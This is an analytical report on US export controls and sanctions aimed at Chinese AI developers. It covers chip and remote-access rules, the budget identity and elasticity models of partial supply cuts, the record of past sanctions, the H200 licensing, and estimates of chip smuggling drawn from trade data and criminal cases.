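# Economic containment of AI development: which inputs and income export controls must cover

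## What does it mean to contain an AI developer economically?

Economic containment of an AI developer means limiting what it can build by restricting what it can buy, rent, borrow or earn. The main case today is the US effort to hold back Chinese developers. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The Reuters article *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* describes this as the biggest shift in decades in US policy on exporting technology to China. Later rules covered chipmaking machines, investment, rented computing power and, for 18 days in June 2026, access to two AI models.

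A sanctioned developer here means an AI developer that cannot legally obtain some inputs or money, either because it is on a list or because of where it has its headquarters. The term includes developers that are only partly restricted. Most of the US rules on Chinese developers are export controls, and a company subject to them can usually still sell its products, borrow from banks and hire.

### What a frontier developer needs

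A company that trains models near the limit of what AI can do needs chips, rented compute (the processing power that trains and runs models), other firms' models, staff, data, electricity and money. Each way of obtaining one of these inputs is an input channel, and foreign governments firmly control only some of these channels.

Export controls can restrict chips more firmly than any other input to AI development. *Beyond Chips*, a review of the controls by the American Action Forum, a US policy institute, attributes this to scarcity and concentrated supply. In the last quarter of 2025, US firms' chips supplied 96 percent of the world's AI compute capacity, and Nvidia's alone supplied 67 percent. The market for chipmaking machines is nearly as concentrated, with the United States, Europe and Japan producing 89 percent of its value added.

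The second way to get access to the same chips is to rent them. Remote access means using chips in someone else's data centre over a network, so no hardware crosses a border. A government can withhold it only if its law reaches the chips or the data centre's owner, and for a long time US law did not clearly reach either. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department had advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its export regulations because the seller ships nothing to the user. A November 2026 rule departed from that advice.

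A developer can use foreign models to replace some of its own work. It can pay for access to a rival's model, train its own model on the rival's outputs (distillation), or start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Governments can interrupt paid access, but they cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. On 12 June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, the first known US export control on a particular frontier model according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic switched the models off for every customer rather than sort users by nationality. The Commerce Department lifted the control on 30 June, as Gold reported in *White House lifts export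 control on Anthropic* (2026).

Staff, data and electricity are harder to withhold, at least from China. The American Action Forum counts data and human capital among China's advantages. Washington can restrict what its own citizens and residents do for advanced Chinese chip factories, but it has no such authority over Chinese engineers working in China. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes how Washington revised those restrictions in 2023. Much training data is text on the public internet, which a developer can copy without a supplier's consent. China's power stations generate more than twice as much electricity as those in the United States, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). A developer in a small country that imports its power would be more vulnerable to a cutoff.

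Money differs from the other inputs because a developer uses it to obtain them. A developer gets money through revenue channels, which are sales, investment, a parent company's profits, state funds and crime. "Income" means money from any of these channels except investment. Coverage and leakage describe how tight a regime is. Coverage is the share of possible sources of an input, including money, that the regime closes. Leakage is supply that reaches the target despite the controls, lawfully or not.

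### The budget identity

Money and chips limit a developer jointly, and a simple identity shows how. Let M be the money available for compute, p the price of a unit of compute, and Q the largest quantity the developer can physically obtain from all sources together, whether licensed, smuggled, rented or home-made. The compute it obtains is then

C = min(M / p, Q)

The number of chips a developer can buy is its compute budget divided by the price per chip, up to the number it can obtain. For example, a hypothetical developer has $3 billion a year for compute, and each chip costs $50,000, including its share of networking, buildings and power. It can buy up to 60,000 chips a year if that many are available to it.

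| Case | Money | Price per chip | Chips it can afford | Chips obtainable | Chips obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight supply | $3 billion | $50,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Tight supply, half the money | $1.5 billion | $50,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Tight supply, double the price | $3 billion | $100,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Open supply | $3 billion | $50,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 |
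| Open supply, half the money | $1.5 billion | $50,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 | 30,000 |

When chip supply is tight, the developer's compute is limited by how many chips it can get. Cutting off half of its funds would change nothing, because $2 billion was already going unspent. The developer loses chips only if its budget falls below $1 billion. When supply is open, money is the limit, and the same cut halves its compute. Whether a developer's income is worth targeting therefore depends on how well the chip controls are working.

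The identity leaves out the link between price and quantity. A buyer who offers more will tempt more smugglers, and closing one source raises prices at the others. It also leaves out stockpiles. When companies asked for longer notice of new rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts. Finally, it leaves out differences in methods, and a developer with better methods gets more capability from the same chips.

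### Stopping, delaying and making dearer

People who argue over whether the controls "work" often have different aims in mind. Stopping a developer means keeping Q, counted across every source, below the compute that some class of model requires for as long as the regime lasts. Delaying it only requires slowing the growth of Q so that the developer crosses that threshold later. Making development more expensive means raising p. In the invented example, doubling the price under tight supply makes the developer spend an extra $1 billion but does not reduce the number of chips it gets.

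How much leakage controls can allow and still work depends heavily on which of these aims they serve. Smuggling 20,000 chips would defeat controls meant to stop a developer that needs 20,000, but it would hardly matter if the controls were meant to keep a lead over a country that buys millions of chips.

Official statements mostly describe the goal as delay. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) lists the aims as sustaining the US lead and slowing China's development of competitive capabilities. The American Action Forum also thinks slowing is the realistic goal, and cites the Cold War controls on the Soviet bloc, which delayed technology but did not keep it out. The aim of US policy since late 2025 is less clear. The United States now allows some sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a strong chip though not its best, and charges a 25 percent tariff on them.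 The tariff can at most make compute more expensive, while the sales increase how much China can get. Brookings describes the idea as keeping Chinese companies dependent on US chips, which is a different aim from delay. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, the Institute for Security and Technology concluded that US policy did not yet have a settled end state or measure of success.

### The legal tools

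The basic tool is the export licence. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the bureau decides who may ship goods that have both civilian and military uses. Much depends on its review policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) reports that some lawyers see a "presumption of denial" as effectively a ban, whereas case-by-case review gives exporters who meet the conditions a chance of approval. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) that opened the way for H200 exports sets eligibility partly by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Chips below 21,000 TPP that also fall under a limit on memory bandwidth qualify for case-by-case review, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what US customers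 receive. Licences govern the purchase of chips and chipmaking machines, but they don't restrict the buyer's money, and on their own they left buyers largely free to rent chips.

Factories in Taiwan make the H200, so a rule that covered only exports from the United States would miss much of the trade. The foreign direct product rule extends US licensing to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. The bureau applied it to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2020 and later widened it to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment generally. The rule covers the same channel as the licence, but worldwide. It does not cover production that uses no US technology, or revenue channels.

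The Entity List names parties that may not receive US-controlled goods without a licence. A listed developer therefore cannot make some purchases that an unlisted company still could. Listing does not freeze assets or forbid investment, and the developer can still sell.

An end-use control requires a licence depending on what an item will be used for, wherever it goes. It can therefore cover renting, as the November 2026 rule on remote access does. Its weak point is proof. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the duty under that rule arises when the exporter or the holder of the chips has "knowledge" of the use. End-use controls also don't cover domestically made chips or any form of income.

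Outbound investment rules forbid US persons to make certain investments in foreign technology companies, or require them to report such investments. President Biden ordered these rules for Chinese chips and some kinds of AI in 2023, the Treasury issued them in 2024, and Congress has since passed the COINS Act on the same subject. The rules cover only American investment and do not affect sales, state funds or investors from other countries.

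Blocking sanctions go much further. The Treasury freezes any assets the target has within US jurisdiction and bars US persons from all dealings with it. This cuts the target off from American chips, cloud services, models, customers and investors. It can still do business at home and with foreigners who do not fear US penalties.

Governments can also restrict buying from the target, through import bans, procurement bans or warnings to customers. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that in May 2025 the bureau advised companies everywhere that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "risks violating" US export rules. Such measures reduce the target's income from foreign sales, but they don't affect its domestic sales or take away any of its inputs.

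### Named firms or a whole country's firms

Any of these tools can apply to named companies or to every company from a given country, and this choice strongly affects coverage. A list of named companies spares firms that pose no concern, but the listed companies can reorganise. Huawei sold its phone business Honor to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, reportedly with some of its research teams. The bureau did not list the new company, which resumed dealings with US suppliers. McGuire (2025) told Congress, in testimony chiefly about chipmaking equipment, that controls on named entities alone cannot keep pace with China's complex corporate structures.

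One fix is to cover subsidiaries automatically. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed parties, a test the Treasury had long used for blocking sanctions. The bureau suspended this "affiliates rule" weeks later as part of a trade truce with China. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027.

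The broader approach is a headquarters test. Since October 2023 the controls on advanced chips have applied to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the chips are going. The government no longer has to identify dangerous firms one by one, but sellers must find out who ultimately owns a customer, and the rule also covers harmless companies. On 31 May 2026 the bureau confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences, and Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported a dispute over whether the loophole had ever existed.

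### US controls from October 2022 to November 2026

The sequence has not run in one direction. Most steps concern chips, and few touch the developers' money.

| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The bureau requires licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China | Congressional Research Service |
| October 2023 | It covers more chips and more countries, and adds the headquarters test | Bureau of Industry and Security |
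| November 2024 | The Treasury publishes its outbound investment rule | Congressional Research Service |
| December 2024 | The bureau restricts high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and lists 140 more entities | Congressional Research Service |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide chip licensing and controls some model weights | Congressional Research Service |
| April 2025 | Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier rules, comes under control | Brookings |
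| May 2025 | The bureau declines to enforce the Diffusion Rule and warns against using Huawei's chips | Mondaq |
| August 2025 | It approves H20 sales to China, with 15 percent of proceeds going to the US government | Congressional Research Service |
| September 2025 | It issues the affiliates rule, then suspends it in November | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China | Congressional Research Service |
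| January 2026 | The H200 and similar chips move to case-by-case review | Federal Register |
| May 2026 | The bureau confirms that Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries need licences | Tech Times |
| June 2026 | The government restricts two Anthropic models on 12 June and lifts the control on 30 June | National Law Review; Gold |
| November 2026 | The remote access rule takes effect and formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |

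Congress may add to the list. The American Action Forum describes four pending bills, which would require better tracking of chips, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, put remote access under export control by statute, and write limits on chip exports into law. Reuters reported in late November 2026 that the chip-tracking bill might pass as part of the annual defence act. As the forum describes them, none of the four bills deals with a developer's income.

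## Why does the last open source of supply matter most?

Export controls that close 90 percent of a developer's sources of chips may have only a modest effect, because the developer will turn to the other 10 percent. Closing most of that remainder can hurt it more than closing the first half of its sources did. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) formalizes this idea. It defines a dominant country's power over a target as the loss the country could cause by withholding the goods and services it controls, which is also the most the target would give up to avoid the cut. This power rises disproportionately as the dominant country nears control of the whole supply of an input. The paper studies threats meant to extract concessions, whereas containment carries out the threat, but the target's loss is calculated the same way.

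### The cost of a partial cut

The result depends on how easily one source replaces another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written s here. If one source becomes 1 percent dearer relative to another, buyers reduce their relative purchases of it by about s percent. When s is constant, a unit of the combined input costs

P = (Σ aᵢ pᵢ^(1−s))^(1/(1−s))

where pᵢ is the price of source i and aᵢ is a weight for its usefulness. Each source's share of spending equals its term in the sum divided by the whole sum. Removing sources that had a combined share c of spending therefore multiplies the sum by 1 − c, and the cost of the input rises by the factor

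P after / P before = (1 − c)^(−1/(s−1))

This holds if s is above 1 and the remaining suppliers keep their prices unchanged.

With s = 3, losing half the supply multiplies the input's cost by 1.41, losing 90 percent multiplies it by 3.2, and losing 99 percent multiplies it by 10. Each halving of the share still open multiplies the cost by the same 1.41, so going from 98 to 99 percent coverage raises the cost by the same proportion as closing the first half of the market.

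| Elasticity s | 50% closed | 90% closed | 95% closed | 99% closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.78 | 2.4 times | 19 times | 47 times | 366 times |
| 2 | 2 times | 10 times | 20 times | 100 times |
| 3 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times | 4.5 times | 10 times |
| 6 | 1.15 times | 1.6 times | 1.8 times | 2.5 times |
| 101 | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.03 times | 1.05 times |

The hypothetical developer's $3 billion buys 60,000 chips when supply is open. At s = 3, the same budget buys the equivalent of about 42,000 chips when controls cover half the supply, 19,000 at 90 percent coverage and 6,000 at 99 percent. Each percentage point of coverage removes about 350 chips over the first half of the range, and about 1,400 between 90 and 99 percent. The loss per point grows with coverage only when s is above 2. At exactly 2, every point removes 600 chips, and below 2 the early points remove the most. The last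 open source is therefore decisive mainly when sources are close substitutes, as chips of similar quality probably are.

As s falls towards 1, the cost of any cut grows without limit. At 1 or below, the buyer needs every source, and losing even a small one stops production, so a regime could succeed with very low coverage. When s is very large, the sources are almost identical, and a cut barely raises the buyer's costs until it is total. In the table's last row, a 99 percent cut raises costs by only 5 percent.

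The formula is weakest in that last case, because a supplier with 1 percent of a market cannot quickly serve the other 99 percent at the old price. Its capacity then sets Q, the quantity limit in the budget identity. This limit helps the government imposing the controls, since chip factories are slow to build and incomplete controls can still restrict supply while the open sources stay small.

### Estimates for the United States and China

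Clayton and colleagues apply a fuller version of the formula to trade and production data for 2019. They divide each country's purchases into finance and everything else, then measure how much of each comes from abroad and how much of that the dominant country supplies. They use elasticities between foreign suppliers from earlier research, 6 for goods and non-financial services and 1.78 for finance. They assume that home products replace foreign ones half as easily as foreign products replace each other. They then calculate how much profit the target's producers lose after rearranging their purchases as well as they can.

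On these figures, the United States acting alone could cost producers in China about 0.6 percent of their profits. A coalition that includes the euro area, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could cost them about 4.2 percent, nearly seven times as much. China alone could cost American producers about 1.0 percent of theirs. The loss to a whole economy would be smaller, because profits are only part of national income. In the simplest version of the model they are a fifth of it, so the coalition's cut would cost China less than 1 percent of its income.

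We can learn little about AI from national averages like these, because they combine chips with soya beans. A loss that is small for China could be severe for one Chinese industry. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that broad categories can hide chokepoints, which are inputs that one side dominates and the other cannot easily replace.

The ranking of the two countries also depends on what counts as a loss. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) simulated cutting trade between each of the 3,160 pairs of 80 economies. The United States lost proportionally less than its partner in every one of its pairs, including the one with China. The simulation counts lost customers as well as lost suppliers, and covers the short run, when prices are fixed and firms cannot substitute one input for another. Clayton and colleagues count only lost inputs, after firms have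 had time to adjust. A sanctioned developer that loses foreign customers also loses revenue, which a calculation based on inputs alone would miss.

### Substitutes within an input, complements between inputs

Different sources of the same input can substitute for each other. A developer that cannot legally buy an Nvidia chip may buy a smuggled one, rent one abroad or use a Chinese one. Controls therefore have to cover nearly all of the combined supply from these sources. Perfect enforcement against direct purchases achieves little if developers can easily rent plenty of chips.

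The inputs to AI development mostly complement each other. Chips are useless without electricity, and no number of engineers can train a large model without chips. If export controls fully cut off one essential input, they don't need to cover the others.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that controls on a cheap input accomplish almost nothing unless they cut off its supply completely. When an input's price rises by 1 percent, the cost of the product rises by 1 percent times the input's share of that cost. Gallium, a metal used in chipmaking, is such a small share of a chip's cost that even a large price rise barely matters. If no gallium is available, however, the factory cannot make the chip.

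An input is easiest to cut off completely when it has few suppliers. According to Akimitsu, a single company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC performs about 90 percent of advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, and three firms make all high-bandwidth memory. Cloud computing is less concentrated, with the top three companies holding 63 percent of the market. A regime can therefore cut off new extreme-ultraviolet machines by controlling one company, but would have to control many to cut off rented compute. China similarly dominates gallium, with about 99 percent of the world's primary production, and it banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

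How far AI inputs can replace one another is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists labour, data, and compute for experiments, training and running models as possible bottlenecks, depending on how easily the other inputs can replace each one. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this for research at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between researchers and raw computing power, which implies that a developer short of chips could make up much of the loss by hiring. When they instead measured compute by the number of experiments it allows near the size of the largest models, the elasticity was about zero, which implies that extra staff would not help at all.

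Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. They had 27 yearly observations and assumed that every firm's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Neither estimate covers the compute needed to train the final model or serve customers, where people are a poorer substitute for chips. Hiring may also do less to make up for a chip shortage once AI systems do much of the research. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on its compute, so a shortage would reduce research labour as well as experiments.

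### Why money is the hardest input to close

A developer can buy the same chips with money from sales, a parent company's profits or state funds, so these sources are perfect substitutes (s is infinite). The developer's budget M is the sum of the money from each source. Cutting off one source lowers M by at most the amount it contributed, and by less if the state or a parent company makes up any of the loss.

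The developer may also have more money than it can spend on chips. In the earlier example of tight supply, a regime would have to remove two thirds of the developer's money before the developer had to buy fewer chips. If the chip controls had also doubled the price, the regime would have to remove only one third. Financial measures are therefore more useful when chip controls raise prices than when they only limit quantities.

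This is consistent with the finding of Clayton and colleagues that finance is a major source of US power. They measure financial services such as payments, settlement and insurance, and exclude asset seizures and bans on investment. The American coalition supplies more than 80 or 90 percent of the foreign financial services that many countries buy, and good alternatives are scarce. Withholding those services can stop a foreign customer from paying a developer, or the developer from paying a foreign supplier. It does much less to a Chinese developer that sells to Chinese customers through Chinese banks. Finance accounts for only about 0.6 percentage points of the 4.2 percent loss that the coalition could impose on China.

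### How targets and third countries respond

The elasticity rises over time as buyers find new suppliers and redesign products. *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities* (Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar, 2023) uses tariff changes to estimate an elasticity of 0.76 in the short run and about 2 in the long run, and finds that trade takes seven to ten years to adjust fully. Taken literally, a short-run elasticity below 1 means that cutting off any source would stop production. At the long-run figure, a 90 percent cut raises costs tenfold, which is severe but survivable for a rich buyer. These estimates are averages over many goods and are not based on embargoes, so they don't measure the elasticity for chips. They do suggest that a cut hurts more after one year than after five, unless the target has stockpiled. Several years of slow adjustment may be enough for a government whose aim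 is delay.

Chinese firms responded to the US chip controls by increasing domestic research and development, according to *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), which used language models to read companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites an October 2024 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, which warned that "design-out" and "design-around" would weaken the controls as a long-term barrier. Roughly, design-out means replacing US parts with other suppliers', and design-around means developing technology that doesn't need the controlled parts.

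A coalition's power rises steeply as its control of supply nears 100 percent, so even a small alternative supplier can weaken it sharply. Clayton and colleagues argue that an alternative with a 10 percent market share lets a medium-sized economy withstand much of the pressure, and that most of the benefit comes as the alternative grows from 1 to 10 percent. In the s = 3 example, that growth lowers the input's cost from 10 times its original level to 3.2 times. They point to Russia, which built up its own payment system after the sanctions of 2014. By their estimate, the American coalition's share of Russia's foreign financial services fell from about 93 to 84 percent, and its financial power over Russia roughly halved. Russia also cut its overall use of foreign finance, which explains part of the drop. The data are poor, and one of the alternative datasets shows the coalition's share nearly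 stable.

Cheap diversification is less plausible for advanced chips. The calculation estimates the effect of buyers shifting some spending to an alternative that is already for sale, so it leaves out the cost of creating one. For the most advanced lithography machines, a target cut off from ASML has no other supplier to buy more from and would have to build one from nothing.

Buying from third countries is a quicker way around the controls. If a regime cuts off 99 percent of supply and the buyer's budget for the input stays the same, all of that spending goes to the remaining 1 percent, whose sales revenue rises a hundredfold. Tightening the regime therefore raises the reward for the last supplier still selling. *The geometry of inconvenience and perverse equilibria in trade networks* (2025) makes the more general point that outsiders have strong incentives to expand trade with both sides.

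Morgan and Xia (2026), in *Bystander on the Fence*, estimate how much such a holdout can weaken sanctions. They model the restrictions on Russian crude oil, treating India and China as a single bystander that can join the sanctions, cooperate with Russia or act alone. Cooperation with Russia fits the observed trade best, and in that case Russia's welfare fell by 0.87 percent. An embargo could have reduced it by 1.45 percent, roughly 70 percent more, if the bystander had acted alone, and by at most 2.15 percent if it had joined the sanctions. Because Russia sells oil, the closest parallel is to a developer's foreign revenue. But a country that resells chips has a similar choice, and the sanctioning government may have to outbid the target for its cooperation.

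### The record of past sanctions

Sanctions fail more often than they succeed. A table in Cato Unbound, an online journal of the Cato Institute, counts 53 successes and 108 failures worldwide between 1970 and 2014, drawing on *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, the standard collection of cases. Sanctions that the United States imposed alone succeeded in 11 of 54 cases, and by subtraction those it imposed with others succeeded in 25 of 57. Before 1970, American sanctions succeeded more often when imposed alone (10 of 19 cases) than with partners (7 of 17). The New York Times (2022) reported a similar overall rate from another collection, the Global Sanctions Data Base, in which 35 percent of objectives were completely achieved. Two of the researchers behind that database cautioned that judging success is partly subjective.

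Scholars long disputed whether sanctions work better when several countries impose them together. Repeated studies of an older dataset found that unilateral sanctions worked more often, contrary to policymakers' intuition. In *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*, Bapat and Morgan (2009) used a newer dataset that also includes threats of sanctions, and found that multilateral sanctions worked more often. The advantage depended on how many issues were in dispute and whether an international institution took part.

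These counts are an imperfect guide to containment because they mostly record whether a government changed its behaviour. An AI developer can refuse every demand and still fall behind for lack of chips. The closest category in the table is sanctions meant to impair a rival's military strength, and 7 of 23 such attempts succeeded after 1970. The record may also overstate how well sanctions would work against a target with many alternatives, because governments are more likely to impose sanctions when the target has few other trading partners (Peksen and Peterson, cited in Chowdhry, Hinz and colleagues, 2023). *Brothers in Arms*, the 2023 paper, also cites Early's study of 96 US sanctions episodes, in which third parties tended to cooperate when the sanctions cost them little and to undermine them when the cost was high.

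Chowdhry and colleagues estimated the economic damage from the sanctions on Iran in 2012 and Russia in 2014 by simulating them in a model of world trade. Enforcing the sanctions jointly rather than unilaterally increased Iran's loss by 20.2 percent and Russia's by 12 percent. But the coalitions inflicted only 38.9 percent (Iran) and 57.8 percent (Russia) of the loss that the same measures would have caused if every country had joined. Adding China alone would have raised Iran's loss by nearly 75 percent and Russia's by about 22 percent. An earlier simulation by Mahlstein and colleagues, using a different trade model, found that China's participation would add little to Russia's loss. The estimated value of closing the largest remaining source therefore depends heavily on how easily trade can move elsewhere in the model, and neither simulation was built for a product as specialised as an AI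 chip.

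## How many restricted foreign chips still get through?

Smugglers have probably brought many more restricted chips into China than licensed exporters have. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, though the true figure could be less than half or more than double that. An H100-equivalent is the processing power of one H100, an Nvidia AI chip from 2022. Licensed sales of the H200 and similar chips began in mid-2026, stopped in November and probably came to fewer than 100,000 chips. The US had approved the sale of nearly 900,000, but China let few of them in.

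### The conditions on H200 exports

Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews an application case by case only if the exporter certifies that the sale meets a list of conditions. An application without those certifications still faces a presumption of denial.

The rule caps a chip's shipments to China at half of its US sales, measured in processing performance and counted since the product's launch. A chip that had already sold well in the United States therefore had a large allowance from the rule's first day. The Institute for Security and Technology cites an estimate that the rule would let Chinese buyers purchase just under 1 million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. The exporter must also show that the sale will not delay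 American orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers.

The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military use and that the buyer screens anyone who uses them remotely. It must give the bureau a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A buyer that rents out the chips needs the bureau's permission to give undisclosed users models trained on them. Before export, an independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment to check that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to pass through the United States, which also lets the government collect its 25 percent tariff.

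The laboratory test is the easiest of these conditions to enforce, because it takes place in the United States. The others depend largely on information from the buyer. The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that US officials can audit compliance once the chips are in China, where a buyer can redirect them or hide the real user behind a shell company.

### From 3.4 million requested to tens of thousands delivered

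Export licence records are normally confidential, but in November 2026 the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published those for H200-class chips. Mathur reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the bureau approved 879,868, about a quarter. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies account for 31 percent of the approved chips, and all are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies. McGuire, the former official who had testified to Congress on chipmaking equipment, questioned whether the department had done any serious security review. The approvals did not necessarily break the rule, because it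 excludes military users as defined in the export regulations and does not refer to the Pentagon's list.

Beijing was the main obstacle to delivery of Nvidia's H200. Chinese customs officials told agents in January 2026 that the chip could not enter the country. Later that month the government approved imports of several hundred thousand, according to The Straits Times' *China gives green light to importing first batch of Nvidia’s H200*, but few arrived. In May, Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that about ten companies had US clearance but none had received a chip, because buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the US export control bureau, told Congress in July that the quantity shipped was "trivial".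 ByteDance and Tencent took their first deliveries in August, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

China's government wants its companies to have enough computing power to compete, but it also wants them to buy Chinese chips. The Institute for Security and Technology describes reports that Beijing tied some import approvals to a 70:30 ratio of domestic to foreign purchases. For most of 2026, China's import policy kept out more H200s than American licensing did, at least among the chips Washington had approved.

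The number of H200s that finally arrived is uncertain, and the published figures conflict. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites two unnamed people who estimated that about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong. Another said that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Nvidia's accounts suggest much smaller shipments. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that licensed sales to China of the Hopper series, which includes the H200, were $2.4 billion in the quarter to late October, about 2 percent of the company's revenue. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is 80,000 chips. A stock of 600,000 would have cost about $18 billion, and Kessler's testimony implies that nearly all of it arrived after mid-July. Either the stockpile is much smaller than the two people said, or Nvidia had not yet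 booked most of it as sales, or many of the chips arrived outside the licences. The company accounts are better evidence than the anonymous estimate, and they fit the reports of 10,000 chips per buyer.

Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, and gave no reason. Chinese companies can still buy weaker foreign chips that need no licence. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a combined list price above $35 billion. The cards are less powerful than the H200, but if Nvidia fills the orders, the three companies will have spent more than 14 times as much on unrestricted cards as all Chinese buyers spent on licensed Hopper chips in the August to October quarter.

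### Traces of smuggling in open records

C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers for restricted Nvidia chips. In the government records it found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. In the trade data it found 50 shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

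These numbers are a minimum. C4ADS counted a chip only where a document named it, and its search of purchasing records covered about six months. Unlike state universities, the private companies that build most of China's large AI models do not have to publish their purchases. Smugglers also have good reason to leave a chip's name off customs forms. C4ADS traced $15.1 million of chips in total, while one US indictment from March 2026 alleges diversion worth more than 160 times as much.

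C4ADS used the company registers to find Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, reportedly more than any other company in Southeast Asia. Its ownership is opaque, and C4ADS thinks some of its ultimate owners may have ties to China. The $4.6 billion is not an estimate of smuggling, because any chips still in Megaspeed's own data centres have not reached China, even if Chinese customers rent them.

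Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sell list in June 2025. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports his testimony that Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed after Megaspeed blocked some inspections, but had found no proof that the company smuggled anything. The Justice Department is investigating, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Until the investigation ends, there is no good basis for counting any particular share of the $4.6 billion as diverted.

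### The criminal cases

Prosecutors can obtain emails, bank records and testimony, so their cases reveal much more than trade data does. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a congressional panel on competition with China, lists six cases between February 2025 and March 2026, five in the United States and one in Singapore. In the largest, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founder of the US server maker Super Micro, and two associates in March 2026 with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia-equipped servers to China. *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) dates the alleged scheme to 2024 and 2025.

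The next largest cases are far smaller. One involves an attempt to order $170 million of servers through Thai front companies. Another involves at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips that the defendants exported or tried to export. A defendant in the $160 million case has pleaded guilty, but most of the other charges remain allegations. The Super Micro indictment therefore makes up well over four fifths of the value alleged in the American cases. A single undetected scheme of that size would nearly double the total, so prosecutions are not a reliable measure of the whole trade.

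In most of the cases, a buyer in a third country, often in Southeast Asia, claims to be the final user, and the seller relies on certificates or audits that the buyer can falsify. Kozlowskyj regards this dependence on paperwork as a central weakness of the controls, and it is why Congress is considering requiring chips to be able to report their location. In November 2026 the administration also increased its oversight of chip exports to several countries outside China.

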